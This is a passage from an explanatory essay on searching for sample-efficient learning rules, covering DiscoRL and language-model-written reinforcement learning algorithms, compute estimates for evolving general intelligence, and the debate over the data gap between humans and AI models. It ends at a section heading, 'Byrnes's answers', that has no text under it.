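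Evolution can train these networks too. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a network that replaces one part of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The replaced part penalises large changes in the agent's behaviour so that one misleading batch of experience can't undo what the agent has learned. The outer loop was an evolutionary search much like Miconi's.

### DiscoRL

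The most successful neural learning rule so far is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. They call the network that acts as the rule a meta-network. To find a good one, they repeat these steps:

1. An agent plays for a short time. At each moment it puts out a probability for each action, along with several predictions. Some of these predictions have no fixed meaning, so the outer loop can find a use for them.
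2. The meta-network takes in what happened, including the agent's outputs and rewards, and produces a target for each output. For example, if the agent gave "jump" a probability of 40 per cent, the target might be 60.
3. The agent's weights change so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents do and adjusts the meta-network so that future updates will work better.

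A large population of agents goes through these steps in parallel, each in its own environment but all using the same meta-network. The meta-network starts out random, so its targets are useless at first.

Despite the population, DiscoRL does not use mutation and selection. The agents don't compete to have copies made of them, and there is only one learning rule at any time. The outer loop improves this rule by gradient descent:

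$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the meta-network's weights, $\theta$ for an agent's weights and $J$ for the agent's reward. The first factor measures how a small change in the rule would change the agent, and the second measures how the agent's change would affect its reward. The outer loop multiplies the two and averages the result over the population.

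To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers follow these effects only through a limited number of updates. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that such cut-offs prevent unstable gradients but also bias the result. Here, the bias probably favours updates that help soon over ones that help much later. Evolution doesn't need these cut-offs. Goldie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which evolution often found better learning rules than gradients did.

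The first version, Disco57, was developed on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, an online summary of the *Nature* article, gives its average Atari score as 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This was higher than the score of any published rule designed by people. Each test agent started from scratch, but the rule had been developed on the same games, so this score can't show whether the rule is general.

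Tests on other environments provide better evidence. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without game-specific help. A second version, Disco103, was trained on Atari, ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional worlds. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks, including three that neither version was trained on. Oh and colleagues conclude that training on more environments, and on more varied and complex ones, produces a better rule.

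These environments differ in what the agent sees and which actions it can take, so the tests go further beyond training than those of the Adaptive Agent. The rule transferred to new worlds, but the new agents still needed a lot of practice, rather than a few attempts, to become competent in them.

DiscoRL also seems to have discovered more than a new version of a known formula. According to *Paper Notes*, some of the agent's predictions that have no fixed meaning rise shortly before important events, such as a large reward, and others carry information about how uncertain its future choices will be. People still designed the agent's architecture, some of its other predictions and how its outputs move towards their targets. Most of the evidence comes from games with a limited set of actions, not from robots, which need continuous control.

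### Does DiscoRL save more data than it costs?

The search found the best version of Disco57 after about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or roughly 34.2 billion steps in total. An ordinary training run on one game takes 200 million steps, so the search used as much data as 171 ordinary runs. Researchers who develop a rule by hand probably run many more experiments than that.

Whether the search saves data overall depends on how much less data each new agent needs. If the rule halved the data an agent needed, it would save 100 million steps per agent and make up for the data used in the search after 342 agents. At a 10 per cent saving, it would take 1,710 agents. The Atari score doesn't show which saving is closer to the truth, because it compares agents after a fixed amount of play rather than by how soon they reach a given level. The rule can be used to train new agents indefinitely,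 so even a small saving per agent could eventually exceed the data used in the search.

One independent comparison suggests that DiscoRL doesn't always save data. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks designed by people. Agents that used the Disco103 rule did better than DQN agents on two tasks and worse on four. On a spacecraft-landing task, for example, the Disco103 agents scored 94 on average and the DQN agents scored 188. These conditions did not favour Disco103, which had developed with larger networks that learned from images over much longer lifetimes. But a rule that was more sample-efficient in general should have beaten DQN, a method from 2013, more often.

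Gaspard mainly wanted to know whether random games could replace human-designed ones in the search for a learning rule. In each game, one random neural network determined how the world changed after an action, and two others determined the rewards. Gaspard kept 16 games in which learning did better than repeating a fixed pattern of actions, then applied DiscoRL's method to them for 225 million steps. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all six human-designed tasks, so some of what it had learned was useful outside random games.

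However, it did worse than DQN on all six. The random games gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps, while some of the human-designed tasks required an agent to prepare for a distant goal. In one, the agent had to swing a jointed arm back and forth until it had enough momentum to reach a target. Agents using the new rule almost always failed at this after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned it by 4 million. Gaspard couldn't tell whether the search needed more varied games, more training or both.

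### Rules written by language models

Random mutations usually break a long program, because its parts depend on one another. A language model can propose larger changes that keep the program working. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to propose such changes. The models either rewrote one major part of a program or combined two programs, guided by the original programs' scores and error messages. The researchers fixed the agent's network in advance. To encourage new ideas, they also forbade standard methods such as temporal-difference learning.

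The programs had to train agents on five tasks: balancing a pole, driving out of a valley, swinging up a jointed arm, landing a spacecraft and running as a simulated cheetah. Each program went through five training runs per task, and its fitness was its average score across the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. After ten generations, the best programs from GPT-5.2 had reached 0.65 and 0.69 in two separate searches, while those from Claude 4.5 Opus had reached 0.37 and 0.47. The researchers tested only the two best programs from GPT-5.2 further.

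The researchers compared the two winners with standard methods on ten tasks, five of which were the training tasks. On the five new tasks, the better winner clearly beat the standard methods only at swimming, where it scored 248 and the best of them scored 95. It tied with them on one task and did somewhat or much worse than the best of them on the other three. The researchers had also tuned the winners' settings after the search and reported the best results, so the scores are not for the rules exactly as they evolved.

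One winning rule learns to predict the effects of the agent's actions, plans a few steps ahead and trains the agent to imitate the first step of the best plans. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the two rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms. The original instructions had also ruled out cross-entropy methods, which repeatedly sample possible solutions and narrow the search around the best ones. The winning planner uses one anyway, without losing any fitness.

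*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve standard methods instead of replacing them. It evolved a separate program for each of 26 pairings of method and task, and every evolved program did better than its starting program. For SAC, a widely used method for controlling robots, the median gain was 39.8 per cent.

But much of that gain came from weak starting programs. On nine of the tasks, the researchers also ran the search from well-tested open-source versions of SAC. The median gain on these tasks was 20.1 per cent when the search started from the researchers' own program and only 2.6 per cent when it started from the open-source ones. On four of the nine, the original open-source program outperformed the evolved version of the researchers' own. This suggests that the search was often closing a gap with well-engineered programs that already existed.

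Small gains are also hard to measure in this kind of search. On a task where a robot moves an object from one place to another, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. With so few runs, luck can easily decide which program scores highest.

### What the searches rewarded

These searches defined a good learning rule in different ways, and not all of them rewarded sample efficiency:

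| Search | Outer loop | Score | Reward for learning sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | Mutation and selection | Accuracy after training | Only if data are scarce |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | Mutation and selection | Average reward during training | Direct |
| Oh and colleagues (DiscoRL) | Gradient descent | Reward after recent updates | Indirect |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Language model and selection | Best reward at any point in training | None within the time limit |
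| Li and colleagues | Language model and selection | Reward after full training | Through early screening |

Sygkounas and colleagues describe their score as independent of learning speed. It also doesn't measure whether an agent keeps what it has learned, and agents trained with the winning algorithms often got worse later in training. When the researchers added a conventional estimate of future reward to one of these algorithms, its results varied less between runs but its best scores fell. Selecting on this score would therefore have ruled out a change that made learning more reliable.

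Li and colleagues unintentionally rewarded early progress. Full training took a million steps, too many to run for most candidate programs, so they screened them after 50,000 steps and again after 200,000. A program that learned slowly at first but did best in the end would probably be screened out.

The best learning rule often depends on how long training lasts. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on tasks where agents had to cooperate while they were all learning. In a navigation task, it did worse than MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups, after about 130,000 steps but better after about a million, so a search that compared them at 130,000 steps would have kept MAPPO.

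A learner's score can also rise because its partners improved. In the shorter navigation runs, teams that used Disco103 improved a lot, but the trained agents did slightly worse than before training when Luo and Li paired them with their original, untrained partners. In a cooking game, MAPPO agents did well with the partners they had trained with but averaged only 3 points with unfamiliar ones, compared with 10 for Disco103 agents. To select for general learners in groups, a search would have to test them with new partners as well as on new tasks.

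### How much the search already knew

The searches usually did better when they started from a human design. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding the same kinds of learning rule. They trained neural networks by evolution or gradient descent, copied the resulting rules into other networks or simple formulas, and prompted o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to write rules as code.

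For the part of PPO that limits changes in behaviour, the language model's formulas did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO's own, which already works on a wide range of tasks. The language model also did best with a simple optimiser, the part of a learning rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Its training data presumably included a lot about optimisers, and the researchers tuned the optimiser's starting learning rate for each environment.

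The language-model search failed at a more complicated optimiser with unusual inputs, such as a measure of how inactive each part of the network had become. Many of its programs produced errors, even though the prompt explained the inputs. When it started from a better human-designed optimiser, its best proposal was nearly identical to that optimiser. Goldie and colleagues couldn't use it to replace the rule from Oh and colleagues' 2020 paper, because they knew of no suitable algorithm for it to start from.

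The language model's knowledge makes the search much more efficient. Goldie and colleagues note that such searches typically test tens of candidates, while an evolutionary search for a single optimiser tested 30,000, even though existing methods gave it a head start. But neural networks trained by evolution or gradient descent were the only rules that made good use of many unfamiliar inputs. Each result came from a single search, so the details may change if the searches are repeated.

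To judge what selection can do, we need to know whether the ideas in a learning rule came from the search or from the researchers. A language model trained on decades of machine-learning research can produce a good rule with very little selection. AutoML-Zero is better evidence of what evolution can find without such knowledge, and its best programs were competitive only with very simple networks. DiscoRL is the best counterexample to the claim that people will have to design the learning algorithm of a general AI, but its outer loop used gradients, and people designed much of the system around the rule.

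### Evolving the search itself

In most of these searches, people decided how many candidates to test, how often to repeat a test and when to stop. In *FREEEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) left such decisions to an AI agent that followed a page of written instructions. They then evolved the instructions. They scored each version by running complete searches with it and measuring how good the results were.

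These searches improved the prompts, tools and procedures around a language model but did not change its weights. A search using the original, human-written instructions improved a new agent by at most 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 to 13.8 points using evolved instructions. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the agent's score on unseen puzzles rose from 55.4 to 69.1 per cent, while the best human-designed search procedure reached 64.0 per cent. On a set of command-line tasks, however, another human-designed procedure did slightly better than the evolved one.

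The evolved instructions also helped on other kinds of task. A version evolved on conversations in which an agent looks up information and uses tools raised the ARC-AGI-2 score to 64.3 per cent. So an outer loop can learn something general about how to search, although this improves the efficiency of the search rather than the agents' sample efficiency.

Kong and colleagues did not evolve learning rules, but their approach could in principle be applied to them. This would take a great deal of training. Sygkounas and colleagues tested at least 240 programs in their search, with 25 training runs each, or at least 6,000 runs. Comparing ten sets of instructions, with one search of that size for each, would take at least 60,000 runs.

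## How much computing would it take?

Selection for sample efficiency is expensive because a breeder has to run a learner through its whole lifetime to get one score. The number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that the search needs is

$$\text{cost} = G \times N \times K \times S \times C$$

Here $G$ is the number of generations, $N$ the number of candidates in each generation, $K$ the number of tasks in a lifetime, $S$ the number of samples per task and $C$ the number of operations per sample. Take 10,000 generations of 1,000 candidates, with 100 tasks per lifetime, a million samples per task and ten billion operations per sample. The search then needs

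$$10^4 \times 10^3 \times 10^2 \times 10^6 \times 10^{10} = 10^{25}$$

operations. A network that learns by gradient descent uses about six operations per weight on each sample, so ten billion operations allow for about 1.7 billion weights, the size of a small language model. At ten samples a second, each lifetime would amount to 116 days of experience.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The example search would take a fiftieth as much computing, so a large AI company could easily run it. Companies don't publish this figure for every model, and the largest run by late 2026 may have been several times bigger.

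The search needs this little computing only because each lifetime takes just $10^{18}$ operations. With 20 years of experience per lifetime instead of 116 days, the search would take slightly more computing than training Grok 4 did. If each candidate had to learn as much as a large language model does, a single lifetime could take $10^{26}$ operations, as many as a large training run. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that level, in February 2025, and on current trends about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027. At $10^{26}$ operations per lifetime, the search's ten million lifetimes would take $10^{33}$ operations, two million times as many as Grok 4.

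According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 can do about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At full speed, which real programs rarely reach, the data centre would finish the less demanding search in about an hour and the more demanding one in more than 10,000 years.

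The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continued, it would take about nine years to go from Grok 4's level to a single run of $10^{33}$ operations. But the cost of training has also risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million now would cost nearly $8 trillion in nine years. If spending stayed the same and only the chips improved, by the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI reports, the same increase in computing power would take about 36 years.

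The search needs less computing per generation as the learners improve, because better learners need shorter lifetimes. Suppose the breeder ends each task when the learner passes a threshold, and the samples needed fall by a constant percentage each generation, from a million at the start to 10,000 at the end. The last generation then uses a hundredth as much computing as the first. The whole search still uses about a fifth of the computing it would have used without any improvement, because the early generations use the most.

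Even this saving disappears if learners that need a hundredth of the samples do a hundred times as much computation on each. A fitness function that counts only samples would not penalise this. The breeder could count operations instead, but would then be selecting for learning that uses little computation, which may favour different learners.

The formula also doesn't give the number of generations needed, and ten thousand is a guess. Natural evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, so researchers have tried to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat it.

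### Counting the brains of the past

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) counted neurons, because testing a candidate probably means simulating its brain. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons. They raised this to $10^{25}$ to allow for all other animals. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under $10^{18}$ neurons in all.

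The computing needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second simulated, and a realistic model of the neuron's electrical activity takes 1.2 million. Modelling the neuron's separate parts would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the realistic electrical model, while a model that treats groups of neurons as units might take one to ten operations per neuron.

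Shulman and Bostrom then estimated that simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. The top of the range follows from their figures, but the bottom seems too low. Even at one operation per neuron per second, $10^{25}$ neurons running a billion times faster than in life would need $10^{34}$ operations per second.

When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer could do $10^{16}$ operations a second. They calculated that a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. The largest data centre of 2026 can do about $3 \times 10^{21}$, although on much less precise numbers. It would still have to be about three billion times faster to reach even $10^{31}$.

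Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report that forecast when AI would transform the world. She compared the computing power needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation that animal brains have done since the first neurons evolved. It rests on the assumption that AI developers' methods will be about as efficient as natural selection.

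Cotra based this anchor mainly on nematodes, a group of tiny worms. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ were alive at any time and that each one's nervous system did the equivalent of 10,000 operations a second, which makes $10^{25}$ a second in total. Animals have had neurons for roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, so the anchor comes to about $10^{41}$ operations.

Cotra's figure is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed that a computer would have to keep up for a year. A year has about 30 million seconds, so their range becomes $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations in all:

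| Estimate | Total operations | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Example search, short lifetimes | $10^{25}$ | one-fiftieth |
| Same search, each lifetime a large training run | $10^{33}$ | 2 million times |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lowest | $3 \times 10^{38}$ | 600 billion times |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 200 trillion times |
| Shulman and Bostrom, highest | $3 \times 10^{51}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ times |

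### What a designed search could leave out

Repeating all of this would be wasteful because very little natural selection was for intelligence. Much of it went into the chemistry of cells, which a computer doesn't need, and into the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Even a useful improvement in intelligence may not spread if large brains use too much energy or lives are too short.

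A programmer can avoid all these problems. The simulated learners can live in safety, take tests of gradually increasing difficulty and breed according to their scores alone. Populations can also be much smaller than in nature, where the food supply determines the number of nematodes, regardless of how many a search for intelligence would need.

Nobody knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say that for all they know it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Saving 5 orders of magnitude from Cotra's $10^{41}$ operations leaves $10^{36}$, or two billion times as many as Grok 4's training used. Saving 25 leaves $10^{16}$, which a single H100 could do in five seconds. That last figure is absurdly low, since people have run much larger searches without producing general intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom's range includes it. A designed search would have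 to save about 14 orders of magnitude to bring the evolution anchor down to the size of Grok 4's training run. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be enough to make the evolutionary route feasible.

Some critics, including Nuño Sempere in his response to Cotra's report, think the anchor is too low because an animal's neurons respond to a world that a computer would also have to simulate. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 research programme, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computing this would add but made little progress.

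The computing power needed to simulate the world is hard to estimate because it depends on how much detail evolution requires. Suppose the world gets as much computing power as the brains in Cotra's estimate, which would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, $10^{25}$ operations a second come to about $2 \times 10^{12}$ for every plot of ten metres by ten. That is more than a home computer needs to run the video game Minecraft, so it would be enough for a fairly detailed landscape. But it is only 10,000 operations a second for each nematode, which leaves little for the soil around it. If intelligence could evolve only in a world simulated down to its molecules, the simulation would be infeasible.

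Shulman and Bostrom think a highly detailed simulation of nature is unlikely to be necessary. A world built to reward abstract reasoning could be simpler than nature and still work better. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but robots can't live faster than real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to set an upper limit by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into operations. They get $6 \times 10^{40}$ at the efficiency of a human brain and $2 \times 10^{40}$ at the lower efficiency of a whole human body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. But the limit depends heavily on the assumptions. About $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If all of it had powered brains that do $10^{15}$ operations a second on 20 watts, the total over a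 billion years would be nearly $3 \times 10^{47}$. To get a limit near $10^{41}$, one must leave out most of that energy or assume far less efficient brains. An energy limit also doesn't cover simulated worlds, because a computer may use much more energy to simulate a falling leaf than the leaf uses to fall.

Cotra's wider forecast was that AI would match people in general ability around the 2050s, which by 2026 looked too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected an efficiency gain of about 30 per cent. Together with growth in computing power itself, this made AI developers' effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

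The evolution anchor had little to do with this error. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10 per cent, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast barely changes with only the anchor based on a human brain. So the forecast's accuracy is poor evidence about how much computing an evolutionary search would take. Faster algorithmic progress would help such a search if it reduced the computing needed to simulate each lifetime. Ten years of threefold annual gains would reduce $10^{33}$ operations to about $2 \times 10^{28}$. But developers made those gains in training single large models, and there is no particular reason to expect the computing needed for simulated worlds to fall at the same rate.

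### Was the Earth lucky?

All estimates based on the Earth's history assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough, but it may usually not be. If human-level intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, a search as good as natural selection would need about a million attempts, and the evolution anchor would rise from $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$ operations.

The human case can't settle this by itself, because every evolved civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however unlikely that was. This observation selection effect applies in both of the cases that Shulman and Bostrom contrast, a universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one where it evolves on one in $10^{1000}$ such planets.

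Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading approaches. Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at first: intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life, or on one in a million. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of the observers who actually exist, for instance all evolved intelligent beings. Under either hypothesis, every such being will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, so the two hypotheses remain equally likely.

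Under the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, there are 100,000 times as many civilisations as if it evolves on one in a million, so the assumption favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 100,000. If the choice is instead between intelligence evolving on most planets and on one in $10^{1000}$, the shift is too large for any realistic evidence from biology to reverse.

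That would be very good news for an evolutionary search, but many people will distrust such a strong conclusion about biology when it rests on almost no biological evidence. The self-indication assumption has other strange results, such as that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The assumption also doesn't imply that intelligence evolves very easily. If intelligence evolved that easily, it would usually appear earlier in a planet's history than it did here, and we might expect to see signs of other civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. The evolution anchor could therefore be too low by the same factor.

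Those who accept only the self-sampling assumption need evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Observers are bound to find that every step towards their own intelligence happened at least once, but nothing guarantees that the steps also happened in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless became intelligent, and so did crows and elephants, separately from our ancestors. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

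This evidence has gaps. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution may have been very unlikely. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution could never have built up to a human level, much as a chess program can't be developed into a general intelligence. Human-level intelligence also evolved only once, but that would be weaker evidence that it's unlikely to evolve if the first species to reach it usually prevents others from doing so, by driving them to extinction or occupying their niche.

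The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period during which the Earth can support life. The chance of completing $n$ such steps in a row within time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Intelligence took about four-fifths of the habitable period, which is some 5.5 billion years long. Among the planets that succeed at all, the share that do so in the first four-fifths is therefore

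$$\left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^n$$

This probability is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, about 1 per cent for twenty and about one in 70,000 for fifty. So human intelligence probably didn't depend on a long series of hard steps.

However, we can't tell from the timing how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. One lock may take a million years on average, but whenever someone succeeds, they have picked it in less than an hour, usually in about the same time as each of the other hard locks. Similarly, a single very hard step could have made human intelligence almost impossible, and we couldn't tell from the timing.

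The effect of evolutionary luck on an artificial search depends heavily on when the luck occurred. A programmer who starts with working neural networks doesn't have to repeat the origin of life or of neurons, so bad odds at those stages wouldn't increase the computing required. The evidence is most reassuring about later stages. Several lineages became clever independently, and Shulman and Bostrom infer from the timing that at most one hard step took place in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But one hard step would be enough to make a search fail if the programmer didn't know how to get around it.

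### What world would the learners need?

Shulman and Bostrom treat the simulated world mainly as something that takes computing power, but it also determines what evolves. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard University's Kempner Institute and elsewhere tested how a world's size and its inhabitants' senses affect what evolves. Their worlds are flat grids of square cells, the largest with up to about 65,000 agents, and each agent has its own small neural network.

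An agent needs water, energy and a building material called biomass. It dies when it runs out of energy or water, when another agent kills it, or when it gets too old. When it has collected enough, it can produce a copy of itself with slightly altered weights. Agents that gather resources well have more offspring, so their behaviour spreads without a fitness function.

One world is a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. The agents soon eat most of the biomass in the sea. Some wander onto land, can't find their way back and die there, and each death moves biomass from the sea to the land. This shrinks the population, but the land becomes rich in food for any agent that can walk inland, eat and return to the water.

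Agents with a compass often evolved these trips, and more reliably in larger worlds. Bejjani and colleagues ran four populations at each size:

| World size in cells | Starting population | Populations that evolved trips | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
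| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Without a compass, only one population in 20 evolved the trips, and every population in the smaller worlds died out. In another 192 runs, Bejjani and colleagues found that populations died out about 25 times as fast in the 128-cell world as in the 512-cell world. The trips evolved about six times as fast in the larger one. Early bad luck is less likely to wipe out a large population, which also produces more mutations. Since population grew with area, the table doesn't separate the effects of space and population size.

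Better senses also helped more in larger worlds. In an ocean world, the researchers compared agents that could see the cells around them with agents that couldn't. In the 128-cell world, populations with vision were about 1.3 times as large as those without it. In the 1,024-cell world, they were 2.8 times as large, because the agents spent less time moving and more time eating.

These results mean that a breeder can't save computing simply by shrinking the population. If a smaller population uses a tenth as much computing but usually dies out, the search may need more computing per success. The results also suggest that selection can't favour a skill if the learner lacks the information the skill requires, however long the search runs.

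The runs also show that simulating even a simple world can add greatly to the computing time. One run in the largest ocean took about 14 hours on a single H100. Each agent's network has only about 22,000 weights, so running the networks of 60,000 agents for two million time steps takes roughly $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations. At full speed, the chip could do that in a few seconds, so most of the 14 hours must have gone on simulating the world, moving data and keeping records. Larger brains would take up a larger share, but a breeder who counts only the learner's own operations in $C$ could badly underestimate the computing required.

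The agents in these worlds evolved instincts. They have no memory and don't learn during their lifetimes, so they can only react to what they sense at each moment. Instinct was enough because the sea stayed in the same place for thousands of generations. The trips evolved in all four populations on an island and on a strip of land between two seas, where an agent that keeps walking east or west will always reach water. Around a lake, where no such simple rule works, the trips evolved in two of four populations, and the other two populations died out.

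To select for fast learning, a designer would have to give the agents memory and make the world differ from one lifetime to the next. For example, the sea could lie in a different direction for each new agent, which would have to find it before running out of water. The theory of the task distribution implies that varying only the sea's direction would produce specialists in finding the sea. Producing general learners would require a world that varies in many more ways, such as the rule-generated tasks on which the Adaptive Agent trained, and each kind of variation increases the number of lifetimes the search needs.

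Aaron Walsman, who led the Kempner project, doesn't present it as a way to build AI systems soon. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), he wonders what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird. He says nobody knows yet whether it would require a simulation on the scale of the entire world or whether a fairly small, well-designed world would be enough.

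## Does AI need this route to become general?

AI companies use gradient descent, rather than evolution, to train one very large network, first on enormous amounts of text and then on practice tasks. Such a network needs far more data than a person does. If general intelligence requires human-level sample efficiency, this approach may fall short, and an expensive search for better learners could be worthwhile. Otherwise, AI could become general without anyone selecting for sample efficiency.

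### How large is the gap?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. He estimates that the most capable models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

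Patel argues that models still learn inefficiently after they have caught up with what every adult knows. If they needed so much data only to catch up, the inefficiency might not matter. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but to teach a trained model one office skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

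Patel concludes that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that learning itself may hardly have become more efficient. He points out that open models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Rivals can train on a model's answers, which they get through its public interface, but they can't copy its design that way. The short lag is therefore some evidence for his conclusion, although rivals also learn from published research and from each other's former staff.

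### What might explain it

Samuel Knoche (2026) thinks in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* that most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and deep learning models comes from unfair comparisons and from known techniques that the largest models don't yet use. He attributes it to people's earlier experience, evolved priors, ability to plan with a model of the world, and brain size.

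Earlier experience clearly affects how quickly people learn. Knoche cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered the graphics of a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, spikes or keys. Players finished the original in under two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the altered version. In a smaller version of the game, a learning program did about as well without most of these cues, because it had never used them. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours already knows what roads, cars and pedestrians are.

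Patel answers that even if all 16 years of a teenager's life count as practice, companies such as Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data. Knoche thinks the cars' small computers explain much of that difference. A small network needs more data to make up for its size. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters (adjustable values such as connection weights), while a human brain has about 150 trillion synapses.

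The two also disagree about how much data a child gets through the senses. Patel estimates that a person perceives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still far less than a model is trained on. Knoche calculates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits, 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. At his rate of four bits per token, that is 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's figure. Much of this information is redundant, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, and nobody knows how much of it a child learns from.

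People born blind provide better evidence than either calculation, because they miss most of this sensory data and are just as intelligent. Patel makes this argument, as does Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, in his comments on Knoche's essay. This is evidence that the volume of sensory data explains little of the gap, but blind children still touch, hear and move through the world, and text can't replace that experience.

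Evolution's contribution is also hard to measure. Patel thinks it can't have worked like the training of a large model, because of the genomic bottleneck. Knoche suggests that genes could instead specify what people find rewarding. Curiosity, for example, makes a learner seek out new situations. The program Agent57, which earned rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common test, including some where random play almost never scores.

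Knoche's strongest evidence concerns planning. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict how a game will develop and plans with those predictions, played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. It beat the human score on 15 of them, and its median score was 1.29 times the human one. It did very badly on some games that reward long exploration, such as the detective game Private Eye, where it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for a person. So programs already match human sample efficiency on fast arcade games, but not on games where people rely on prior knowledge, such as what a detective does.

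### Byrnes's answers

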